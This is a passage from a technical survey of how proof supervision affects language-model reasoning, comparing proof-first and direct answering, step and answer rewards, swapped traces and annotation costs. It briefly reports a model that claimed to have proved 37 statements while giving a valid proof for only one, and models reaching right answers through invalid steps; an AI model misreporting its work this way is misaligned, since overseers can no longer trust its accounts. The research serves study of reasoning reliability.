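Gontier and colleagues' finding doesn't hold for every kind of puzzle. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on true-or-false statements in propositional logic, with Lean proofs for some models and only answers for others. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, in its 7-billion-parameter version for the pigeonhole puzzles and its 32-billion-parameter version for the rest.

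| Statements | Direct answer | Proof first |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 78.6 | 88.3 |
| Only "if … then" | 34.8 | 76.4 |
| Whether a given item appears in a list joined by "or" | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Pigeonhole puzzles, about fitting pigeons into too few holes | 83.4 | 36.6 |

Writing a proof helped on the two collections with the most varied statements and hurt on the two narrower ones. It hurt most on the pigeonhole puzzles, which need the longest proofs. About half of the proof-first attempts there reached the length limit before giving an answer. This problem differs from the one Gontier and colleagues described, because a model that never finishes its proof gives no answer even if every step is sound.

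The large gain on "if … then" statements comes partly from a mismatch between the training and test data. In training, 99% of these statements were true, but only 14% of the longer test statements were. Models that answered directly tended to answer "true" anyway. If true and false statements count equally, the direct models score 59.1% and the proof-first models score between 66.6% and 69.6%. This reduces the gain from 42 points to about 10 at most.

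Tong and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from having trained on proofs or from writing one before each answer. They made two copies of a model that had learned to write proofs, then kept training one with proofs and trained the other to answer immediately. Across all kinds of statements, median accuracy was 82% for the proof-writing copy and 69% for the direct copy, although the direct copy did better on lists and pigeonhole puzzles. Earlier proof training was therefore not enough to give the direct copy the benefits of writing a proof. The experiment had no matching model that had never been trained on proofs, so it can't show whether the earlier training helped the direct copy at all.

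Many correct answers still came with bad proofs. For 100 longer "if … then" statements, a 7-billion-parameter model got 59 answers right, but only 23 of those came with a derivation that passed Lean's checks and supported the answer as far as it could. The model claimed to have proved 37 of the statements but gave a valid proof for only one. Writing a derivation can evidently help a model even when the derivation is faulty.

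### A simpler model of the trade-off

To see how variety and depth could have opposite effects, Tong and colleagues studied a much simpler task with a one-layer transformer. The task has *B* separate chains of *D* symbols each, and the model must decide whether one symbol leads to another. They trained it on pairs that are close together and tested it on pairs further apart. In the proof-first version, the model lists all the symbols in the second symbol's chain before it answers. For a model of width *H*, which is the size of its internal vectors, they found:

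| | Direct answer | Proof first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distant pairs as *B* grows | falls in proportion to 1/*B*² | stays the same |
| Greatest *D* it can learn | proportional to *H* | proportional to √*H* |
| Greatest *B* it can learn | proportional to *H*² | proportional to *H*² |

Doubling the width therefore lets the direct model handle chains twice as long, but the proof-first model only about 1.4 times as long. The proof-first model gains less because it has to pick out the relevant symbol from a list that grows with the chain. But the list also makes distant pairs resemble the training examples, because it includes a symbol close to the starting point whichever pair the question asks about. The direct model has no such list and tends to reject distant pairs that are connected.

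When the model stopped its list as soon as it found the starting symbol, it generalised much worse. Long proofs had a similar advantage over short ones in most of Gontier and colleagues' comparisons, so leaving out unnecessary steps doesn't always make a proof better for training. Tong and colleagues caution that the simple task doesn't fully explain their results with larger models, whose main problem on deep puzzles was failing to stop.

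A model may not need annotated proofs to learn to write useful steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer learned to follow chains through reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On chains of 12 symbols, it trained on examples that needed at most four steps and then generalised to examples that needed up to 11. According to the paper, this works only with the right data, and the theory behind it depends on how many training examples need just a few steps. For tasks this simple, training on suitably easy questions may therefore replace writing out their proofs.

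## How proof training affects large language models

A large language model has usually seen many worked solutions before anyone trains it on proofs, so it can write a plausible derivation from the start. Proof supervision then mostly changes which derivations the model prefers. Trainers use it in three ways:

| Use | Who writes the proof | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A person or another model | Every word of the proof |
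| Step rewards | The model itself | A score for each step |
| Whole-proof rewards | The model itself | One verdict from a checker |

In answer-only training, the model may write its own derivation, but if the answer is right, an invalid derivation gets the same reward as a valid one.

### Step labels in 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, to compare imitation with answer-only training. They fine-tuned one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model on solutions written by people. They gave another copy only five worked examples in its prompt, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on those that reached the right answer, and then repeated the process. In testing, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer.

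The two models were about equally accurate, with 22.3% of answers wrong after imitation and 23.5% after answer-only training. But 19.8% of the answer-only model's correct answers came with a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the imitating model. One such answer was to a problem asking how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied six by two and got the right answer.

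The step-error figures are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The error rates are 4.8% for imitation and 7.9% for answer-only training when counting only errors that both raters saw, and 18.0% and 31.7% when counting errors that either rater saw. Imitation has the lower rate either way, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues also trained models to score solutions, one using answer labels and another using 9,856 step labels. Using a scorer to choose among the imitating model's solutions reduced the share of right answers with a wrong step from 11.4% to 4.4% with the answer-trained scorer and 3.5% with the step-trained one. The answer-trained scorer's judgements of individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising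 a bad step is easier than working out whether the answer is right. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps might more often lead to good outcomes.

The type of supervision made no visible difference to generalisation. All the models gave wrong answers to between 60% and 70% of pre-algebra problems from MATH.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Annotators supplied about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, and the researchers used these labels only to train a scorer. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each test problem, the scorer chose one, and a program checked the chosen solution's final answer. The experiment therefore measured how well the scorer picked solutions with correct answers. It didn't measure whether those solutions were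 valid, or whether step labels would have improved the solver.

The step-trained scorer chose a right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat a scorer trained on answer labels, which did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. Uesato and colleagues had found a much smaller difference, with 14.1% of answers wrong for the step-trained scorer and 14.8% for the answer-trained one, but they used easier problems and about 1% as many step labels.

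The two GPT-4 scorers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with small models. They had their large step-trained scorer, instead of human annotators, label identical sets of solutions. One group of small scorers learned whether each step was correct, up to the first mistake. A second group learned a single verdict on the whole solution, and a third learned only whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Whole-solution verdicts worked better than answer labels, and they attribute this second gap to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

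The large step-trained scorer also did better on 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for the most common answer. On the 45 calculus questions, the answer-trained scorer did worse than taking the most common answer (68.9% against 80.0%). These results are better evidence than the pre-algebra test that step labels help with unfamiliar problems, though only for choosing among solutions that a model has already written.

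### The move to final-answer rewards

The best-known published training methods for reasoning models don't use labels for individual reasoning steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from automatic checks of its answers and output format, and Kimi K1.5, whose training also depended largely on final answers. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times, then makes it more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the group's average.

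Answer labels contain less information than step labels, so one might expect a model to need vastly more examples to learn from them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this isn't always so. In their setting, a solution has *H* steps, each step has a hidden score, and the trainer sees only the total. The trainer looks for the scoring rule whose step scores best add up to the observed totals. That rule can then predict the average score of a new model, and with high probability its error is at most about

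```
H^(3/2)  ×  √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )
```

*n* is the number of scored solutions, |*R*| is the number of candidate scoring rules, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures how well the training solutions cover what the new model does. If the new model takes a particular step at some point in a solution ten times as often as the model that wrote the training solutions, *C* is at least 10.

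If *C* stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions for the same guarantee. That is a large increase, but with exponential growth the number required would soon be impractical. Jia and colleagues conclude that the answer labels contain enough information, so any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from weaknesses in the training algorithms.

*C* is the weak point in applying this to language models. In a written proof, the model's position is the whole text so far, so different texts never lead to the same position. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each step of a ten-step proof, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to write the whole proof, and *C* is at least 1,024. Coverage can therefore worsen exponentially with proof length, unless the trainer can treat differently worded steps as the same.

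*The Critical Horizon* analyses a setting where coverage worsens exponentially, so Jia and colleagues' reassuring result doesn't apply. In this setting, each later step weakens the link between an early step and the outcome. If each one preserved 85% of the signal, about 4% would be left after 20 steps, and a trainer would need roughly 26 times as many solutions to learn whether the early step was good. In theory, step labels therefore have the largest advantage in long derivations where an early mistake hardly changes the chance of success. This is consistent with the similar error rates that Uesato and colleagues found on school arithmetic problems, which are short.

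### Rewarding steps and whole proofs

Many theorems have no final answer to compare with a key, so training on them requires grading the proof itself. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write ordinary-language proofs from grades based on a marking scheme. With the training method GRPO, the model can learn nothing about success from a problem if every attempt fails, so the researchers chose 16 attempts per problem, which left only 2–3% of problems without a successful attempt.

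Lean can also provide the verdict, but checking takes time. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) compares three rewards for a prover with 8 billion parameters: Lean with a 60-second limit per proof, Lean with a 13-second limit, and a hybrid of Lean and a model that predicts Lean's verdict. All three raised the share of 488 formal competition problems that the prover could solve in one attempt. The hybrid reached 62.2%, a higher share than the 13-second limit achieved with the same total checking time.

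The time limit can cause valid proofs to be counted as failures. When the researchers gave 870 timed-out proofs up to ten minutes each, Lean finished checking 797 and accepted 463 of those. With a short limit, the prover may learn to write proofs that are quick to check and avoid valid ones that take longer.

A verdict on a whole proof, like a label on an answer, doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), Lean supplied rewards for individual tactics as well as for whole proofs. With whole-proof rewards alone, the prover improved slowly and levelled off early. Combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone.

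Comparisons of models trained with and without step rewards may favour step rewards if they ignore the extra computing power needed to calculate them. A common way to reward steps without a proof checker is to stop at each step, have the model finish the solution several times, and count how often it gets the right answer. Jia and colleagues provide theoretical support for this approach by proving that the amount by which a step changes the expected result can serve as an ideal step reward. But generating the extra solutions takes computing power, so if two models train for the same number of rounds, the one with step rewards will have used much more of it.

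*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) counts every generated token against a fixed budget and compares the methods on six models. The researchers also had to change their training settings, because under the settings from their earlier equal-round experiments, every method deteriorated or collapsed over the new runs, including the one with answer rewards alone. A result in favour of either kind of reward can therefore depend on training settings unrelated to proofs.

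Even a fair comparison of this sort couldn't settle whether rewarding valid steps is worth the resources it takes, because its step rewards come from final answers. A wrong step that the model usually recovers from would still score well. To settle this, researchers would have to train one model with verdicts on its proofs and another with only answer labels, using the same problems and the same total budget, with the checker included in that budget.

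### A model trained on textbook proofs

The largest recent gains from imitation come from Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on TOME-Math, a collection of 364,631 proof records that language models had prepared from university textbooks. The table compares the fine-tuned model's scores, in percent, with those of the base model before fine-tuning and those from training on MathInstruct, the best of three older collections.

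| Test | Base model | MathInstruct | TOME-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs from textbooks kept out of training | 13.3 | 35.9 | 43.9 |
| Textbook questions with a definite answer | 32.9 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| MiniF2F (competition problems) | 34.5 | 52.1 | 57.4 |
| ProofNet (undergraduate proofs) | 17.1 | 32.9 | 43.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems, final answer only) | 68.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2026 (harder competition, final answer only) | 8.4 | 12.0 | 10.2 |
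| Mean | 29.2 | 41.1 | 45.8 |

Training on proofs didn't make the model's final answers less accurate, and on MATH-500 it raised accuracy by nearly eight points. Training on MathInstruct raised it by more than four, so at least half of the gain from proofs may come from training on worked mathematics of almost any kind. On AIME, training on MathInstruct helped more than training on proofs.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proofs. The older collections date from 2023 and 2024, so any model-written solutions in them came from weaker models than those used for TOME-Math, which include Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They also cover different mathematics. MetaMath, for example, is built from school and competition problems. Each model was trained on its collection once, and the collections range from 262,000 to 1.8 million examples, so the amount of training also differed. Fang and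 colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in several respects and don't attribute the whole gain to the textbook structure.

The comparison also lacks a model trained only on answers. MathInstruct and its rivals contain worked solutions too, so the table compares different kinds of derivations. Most TOME-Math questions require a proof and have no answer label to train on, so a direct comparison with answer-only training would be hard to set up.

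Fang and colleagues' controlled experiments are more informative about how to arrange proofs. Shuffling the same records instead of keeping them in textbook chapter order lowered the score on textbook proofs from 43.9% to 39.9%. Removing the records that prove steps the textbooks skip lowered that score to 38.7% and the MATH-500 score to 73.8%. But those records make up 46% of the collection, so the loss may come partly from having less data.

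In another experiment, Fang and colleagues trained six models, each on one field such as topology or probability, and tested each on the other five. On average, a model scored 92% as high in an unfamiliar field as the model trained on that field. The topology and differential geometry models did 29% better on probability than the probability model. The researchers infer that the models learned reusable patterns of proof. That seems likely, but the 92% overstates how much of the training carried over, because it includes problems that the base model could already solve.

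### Traces from the wrong maze

If training on proofs helps because of their content, then training on proofs of something else should not help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A*, solved each maze and recorded every cell it considered, along with the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. This record, or trace, is a derivation of the route, and a program can check it.

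Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to write the correct trace and then the route. Others learned from "swapped" data, in which each maze had the correct route but a trace from a different maze. A third group learned to write only the route. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a working route. The researchers report route-only results only for training on mazes without loops.

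| Training mazes | Test mazes | Route only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Without loops | Random-walk caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Random-walk caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it usually matched or beat the model trained on correct ones. Its lead on the random-wall mazes held when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They took this as a sign that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

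Rewarding a model's answers can evidently make the proofs it has learned to write less reliable, but doesn't always do so. One model was trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, then given reinforcement learning on the final route. Its accuracy on those mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its working routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. With the loop-free mazes, validity stayed at about 98%.

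One reason for the swapped model's lead may be that the models trained on correct traces made more formatting errors. Between 31% and 36% of their traces contained one, compared with 4% to 10% for the swapped models. A broken trace harms a model that relies on it, much as the family-relationship models of Gontier and colleagues went wrong after their own faulty proofs, but not a model that has learned to ignore it. This doesn't explain why the swapped model did so much better than the one that wrote only the route. The extra text may have let it do more computation, although Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit from rows of dots in a model that hadn't trained on them.

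The result looks different in a model that has already learned from ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the traces written out in English:

| Test mazes | Route only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Random-walk caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

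They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because swapped traces still gave large gains over the model before fine-tuning. But training on routes alone also gave large gains, and it beat swapped traces in every row except the last. Correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors by 21 points. Their own data therefore suggest that the content of a proof matters for pretrained models, at least on some unfamiliar mazes.

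Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Beyond Semantics*, tried swapping again with synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Traces in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
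|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Valid, but with the first 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| Valid, but with the first 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From a different problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

In arithmetic, swapped traces were no better than no traces, and the model could solve harder problems only with traces that matched the problem. This may differ from the maze result because a route is a long list of moves that the model can work out as it writes, while an arithmetic answer is a single number, so any written working has to come before it.

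The scrambled traces show that a derivation can be useful without being readable. The scrambling put the names and numbers from the opening sentences in random order but removed none of them, and it left the remaining sentences intact. The model still benefited from these traces, although the checker rejected every trace the model wrote.

Training only on valid traces didn't guarantee valid traces on harder problems. When the model trained this way answered correctly, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time on problems with 23. About half of these invalid traces had sound grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

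### Learning from solutions with wrong answers

Real training data are unlikely to contain proofs of a different theorem, but much more likely to contain proofs with a few mistakes, which seem to do surprisingly little harm. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained some models on the 22,222 solutions with right answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong answers. On five mathematics tests, the models trained on solutions with wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as the others, and their improvement over the untrained models was 94.7% as large.

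Models trained only on wrong answers even got better at the problems they had trained on. One 4-billion-parameter model went from about 13% to 34.6% on those problems, compared with 36.4% when trained only on right answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into sustained step-by-step reasoning.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about the value of valid proofs, because Yu and colleagues sorted solutions by their final answers. A long solution with one slip can consist almost entirely of correct steps, and some of the solutions with right answers probably contained bad steps too. The wrong answers will also have come more often from harder problems, and training on those problems may have offset some of the harm from the errors. A better test would compare valid and invalid solutions to the same problems,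 with the same final answers.

Who wrote a solution may matter more for training than whether it is correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models sometimes did better when trained on solutions written by other models than on correct human-written ones, even when the model-written solutions reached wrong answers. It attributes this to differences in the distribution of the text. A careful human proof can therefore be worse training data than a model-written one, even if it is better to read.

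## What human proof annotation costs compared with answer labels

The answer label for a school arithmetic problem is one number, and a program can use it to grade every solution a model writes to that problem. Step labels cost much more because someone has to read each solution line by line. A proof has no short answer to compare, so someone has to read the whole argument anyway, and answer labels lose most of their price advantage.

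### Counting the judgments

Suppose trainers have *N* problems, a model writes *n* solutions to each, and each solution has *m* steps. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, worked out how the number of judgments grows. The last column gives the number for 1,000 problems with 8 solutions each and 10 steps per solution.

| What people label | Judgments | Example |
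|---|---|---|
| Every step | *N* × *n* × *m* | 80,000 |
| Every solution as a whole | *N* × *n* | 8,000 |
| The answer to each problem | *N* | 1,000 |

The last row assumes that each problem has a single right answer. If so, a program can also check the final step of each solution, which reduces the 80,000 step judgments to 73,000.

Yu, Gao and Wang sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,473 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Step labels required 2,619,923 judgments, 350 times as many as answer labels. Most of the difference comes from sampling 100 solutions per problem, since the solutions averaged only 4.5 steps. The ratio compares numbers of judgments, not working hours, because GPT-4 supplied the step labels.

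They also used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Many puzzles have several solutions, so each attempt needs its own verdict instead of a comparison with a single reference answer. There were therefore only about four step labels per verdict.

Counting judgments exaggerates how much more work it takes to label steps than whole solutions. A judge who accepts a ten-step proof has to read all ten steps, and one who rejects it has usually found a mistake. Lightman and colleagues note that when a problem has no easily checked answer, judging a solution amounts to looking for its first mistake. Their labellers mostly stopped at the first mistake, which also reduces the number of labels. If half of the 8,000 solutions in the example were wrong, with the first mistake at step 5 on average, people would label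 60,000 steps instead of 80,000.

Annotators who stop at the first error can miss a more serious one, because the first is often a minor slip and a later one ruins the argument. For this reason, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked experts with PhD-level training to read model-written proofs to the end. The experts separated fatal errors from recoverable ones and suggested corrections. These annotations are more useful for training a checker, but each proof takes longer to annotate.

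### From judgments to a budget

A rough budget needs a few more quantities:

```
         items needed  ×  readings per item  ×  hours per reading  ×  hourly pay
cost  =  -----------------------------------------------------------------------  +  set-up
                          share of the work that is usable
```

The judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed on about 90% of the proofs that two of them graded. At that rate, having two people read each of the 8,000 solutions and a third settle disagreements would take almost 16,800 readings.

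A sizeable share of the labels collected can be unusable for training. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels for OpenAI's PRM800K dataset but used only about 800,000 for training. They dropped the rest, about a quarter, either because the labels served only for quality control or because the labeller couldn't finish the task.

Set-up includes finding people who can do the work. For most of the PRM800K labelling, applicants first had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the work and removed labellers whose work got worse. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues built a grading website and ran a pilot on about 300 proofs. One person coordinated the judges and another maintained the software.

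### The time it takes to write a proof

EntailmentBank, the set of school-science proofs on which Yang and colleagues tested NLProofS, has unusually clear records of the annotation labour. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) trained three graduate and undergraduate students to write proofs of the answers to multiple-choice questions. The students had to include everything a young child would need to know. One step, for example, combines "an animal requires warmth for survival as the season changes to winter" with the fact that thick fur can keep an animal warm.

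A drag-and-drop tool suggested relevant facts, and a second annotator reviewed each step. The whole process took about 20 minutes per question:

```
1,840 proofs × 20 minutes  ≈  613 hours      (the reported total is about 600 paid hours)
600 hours ÷ 5,881 steps    ≈  6 minutes per step
```

The questions came from a set of 7,787 that already had answer labels. Dalvi and colleagues wrote proofs for fewer than a quarter of the set because of the time it took. At the same rate, proofs for the full set would have taken about 2,600 hours.

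Longer proofs take disproportionately more time to write. For *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024), six students with a background in formal logic wrote 1,430 proofs for logic problems in realistic English and recorded how long they took. Proofs of one to five steps took five minutes on average, and proofs of six or more took an hour. The longer proofs therefore took twelve times as long, though most had six to ten steps, perhaps three times as many as the short ones. The researchers explain that annotators had to work out a long derivation before they could write it down.

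About 26% of the proofs had six or more steps, which gives a rough total:

```
372 long proofs × 60 minutes    =  372 hours
1,058 short proofs × 5 minutes  ≈   88 hours
```

The longer quarter of the dataset therefore took about four fifths of the writing time. A budget that assumes a fixed time per step would badly underestimate the cost of deep proofs.

Those 460 hours don't include the time the students spent checking the proofs in pairs. Despite this checking, many of the proofs have flaws. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) used a language model to translate the steps of 386 P-FOLIO proofs into formal logic and a program to test whether each step followed from the premises it cited. Only 202 proofs passed every check.

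Most of the failures were minor. Of 230 steps that didn't follow from their cited premises, 191 did follow from the full set of premises, so the annotator had usually left out a premise or cited the wrong one. Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors and the rest to errors in the translations or the dataset. A trainer could probably use most of these proofs as they are to teach a model to draw sound conclusions, but would have to pay for more corrections to teach it to cite its premises accurately.

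### The time it takes to judge one

Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 experts for QEDBench, their test of university-level proofs, and matched them to problems in the fields they publish in. The experts spent more than 1,000 hours on five models' proofs for 272 problems, or at least 44 minutes for each of the 1,360 proofs. Two experts graded each proof where possible, so each grading took roughly 22 minutes. In that time, the expert scored the proof, justified the score and marked any errors.

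The 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. If each had worked 40 hours a week, they would have spent 2,080 hours in total, or about 25 minutes per proof. They probably spent less, since some graded far more proofs than others. Judges could also decline proofs that were too convoluted, and Dekoninck and colleagues designed the process assuming that nobody could spend hours on each problem.

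Labelling every step to a high standard takes much longer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad problems. A step counted as correct only if the solution also justified everything it relied on. The work took over 500 hours:

```
500 hours ÷ 200 solutions  =  2.5 hours per solution
500 hours ÷ 1,860 steps    ≈  16 minutes per step
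```

These hours include three rounds of review after the first labelling. If all four passes took equally long, each took about 38 minutes per solution, though the first labelling probably took longer than the reviews.

The PRM800K labels are harder to convert into hours. At 30 seconds each, the 1,085,590 labels would have taken about 9,000 hours, and at two minutes each, about 36,000. The labellers judged solutions to high-school competition problems. Lightman and colleagues gave them the correct final answers to help them notice their own misunderstandings, so the project needed answer labels as well as step labels.

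The table compares the datasets for which an estimate of the time is possible.

| Dataset | Work | People | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Writing a school-science proof | 3 trained students | 20 minutes, with review |
| P-FOLIO | Writing a logic proof | 6 students who had studied logic | 5 minutes if short, 1 hour if long |
| Open Proof Corpus | Judging a competition proof | 13 olympiad veterans | at most about 25 minutes |
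| QEDBench | Scoring a university-level proof | 48 experts with PhD-level training | about 44 minutes, usually for two readings |
| Hard2Verify | Labelling every step of an olympiad solution | Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees | 2.5 hours, with three reviews |

The writing projects used much easier problems than the judging projects, so we can't conclude from them that writing a proof is quicker than judging one. A fair comparison would time people at both tasks on the same problems.

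### A budget for 1,000 problems

Papers report annotation prices less often than hours. *NaturalProver* (2022), a project on models that write mathematical proofs, paid annotators at least $20 an hour and spent about $5,000 in total on human evaluation. Each step required several judgments, because annotators assessed whether it was correct and whether it was useful, and recorded the types of error it contained.

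Applying that rate to the example of 1,000 problems gives the following. The time for an answer label is a guess.

| Work | Time assumed | Hours | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer label per problem | 5 minutes | 83 | $1,700 |
| One written proof per problem | 1 hour, as for a long P-FOLIO proof | 1,000 | $20,000 |
| One verdict on each of 8,000 solutions | 22 minutes, as for one QEDBench reading | 2,900 | $59,000 |
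| Labels for every step of 8,000 solutions | 2.5 hours per solution, as in Hard2Verify | 20,000 | $400,000 |

These estimates are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the times in different rows come from different subjects. The rate of $20 an hour is also too low for the last two rows, since a mathematician with a doctorate is unlikely to work for that. Answer labels may cost even less than the table shows, because exam questions usually come with an answer key.

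The gap between the last two rows comes mostly from the extra readings and the stricter standard. A single careful reading that also marks the first mistake might cost little more than a plain verdict.

Writing proofs is relatively cheap in the table because trainers need only one proof per problem, however many solutions the model writes. They can also reuse that proof with later models and give it to judges as a reference. Step labels apply to particular solutions, so a new model that makes different mistakes may need new ones. However, step labels show trainers where their own model goes wrong.

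### Why proofs in puzzle datasets seem free

The RuleTaker and ProofWriter experiments had none of these expenses, because the program that generates the puzzles also generates the proofs. Saha and colleagues, who trained PRover on such proofs, still describe proofs as expensive to obtain.

PRover's full training set has about 70,000 questions. At P-FOLIO's rate of five minutes per short proof, people would have needed about 5,800 hours to write one proof for each question. They could not reasonably have written all the alternative proofs that the dataset also lists. P-FOLIO has only one proof per problem, although its pilot study showed that different annotators sometimes prove the same conclusion in different ways.

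A gain in accuracy from proof annotations in these puzzles is therefore weak evidence that they are worth buying elsewhere. Even a gain of one percentage point is worthwhile in an experiment where proofs cost nothing, but a trainer who has to pay for them would want to know how much the same money would have helped if spent on more problems with answer labels.

Program-generated proofs also follow templates, whereas people vary their wording and use more kinds of inference. Yu, Han and colleagues report that training a small Llama model on P-FOLIO improved its performance on three other logic datasets by at least 10%. This suggests that a modest number of human-written proofs can help a model with problems beyond those they cover, although it doesn't show that answer labels for the same problems would have helped less.

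### What the cheaper labels leave out

Answer labels are cheap only when answers are short and a program can compare them, as with the whole numbers in GSM8K. In Hard2Verify, 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended questions, which have no such answer. When the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, every attempt reaches the required conclusion, so only the argument can be right or wrong. Someone then has to read each attempt, and the cost grows with *N* × *n*.

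Even when answers are easy to check, a right answer can come from wrong reasoning, as o3's often did in the Open Proof Corpus. Yu, Gao and Wang also found that, in the Game of 24, a scorer trained on answer labels chose among complete solutions better than scorers trained on step labels. This was partly because it accepted solutions with faulty steps that still reached the right answer, which is an advantage when only the final answer is checked.

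Step labels also contain more information about each solution. Lightman and colleagues argue that on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere, learning that another one is wrong tells a model very little. Suppose 95% of ten-step solutions are wrong and the first mistake is equally likely to be at any step. In bits, the standard unit of information, a verdict and the position of the first mistake are worth

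```
verdict alone                  0.05 log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 log₂(1/0.95)  ≈  0.29 bits
verdict and first mistake      0.29 + 0.95 log₂(10)                   ≈  3.4 bits
```

Recording where the mistake is makes the label about twelve times as informative. If half the solutions were right, it would make the label less than three times as informative. When people have to read the solutions anyway, this seems well worth the small extra effort.

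Answer labels do better than proof annotations per hour of human work. One label can grade any number of solutions to the same problem, so a trainer can make up for the limited information in each grade by grading more solutions, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and computing power is affordable.

Yu, Gao and Wang tested whether the additional labels improved results. While a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several GSM8K solutions at once, a scorer decided which unfinished ones to continue. With 20 candidates, 65.8% of the resulting solutions had the right answer when the scorer had learned from answer labels, and 65.9% when it had learned from step labels. The 350-fold increase in judgments therefore improved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, although errors in GPT-4's labels may have weakened the step-label scorer. Both scorers learned from the same large set of solutions,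 and Yu, Gao and Wang acknowledge that answer labels might need far more solutions than step labels to work well.

In the Game of 24, labelling steps as correct or incorrect led to worse search results than labelling answers. A player with 4, 9, 10 and 13 can correctly write 4 + 9 = 13, but no combination of the remaining 10, 13 and 13 makes 24. With 20 candidates, the model solved at most 53.3% of the puzzles when a scorer trained on step correctness guided the search, compared with 78.7% for a scorer trained on answers. A third scorer, trained to approve only steps that could still lead to 24, also reached 78.7%. A program produced the labels for that scorer by listing every solution, but in a real proof an annotator would have to judge whether a correct step can still lead to a complete proof, which can be much harder than checking that the step follows.

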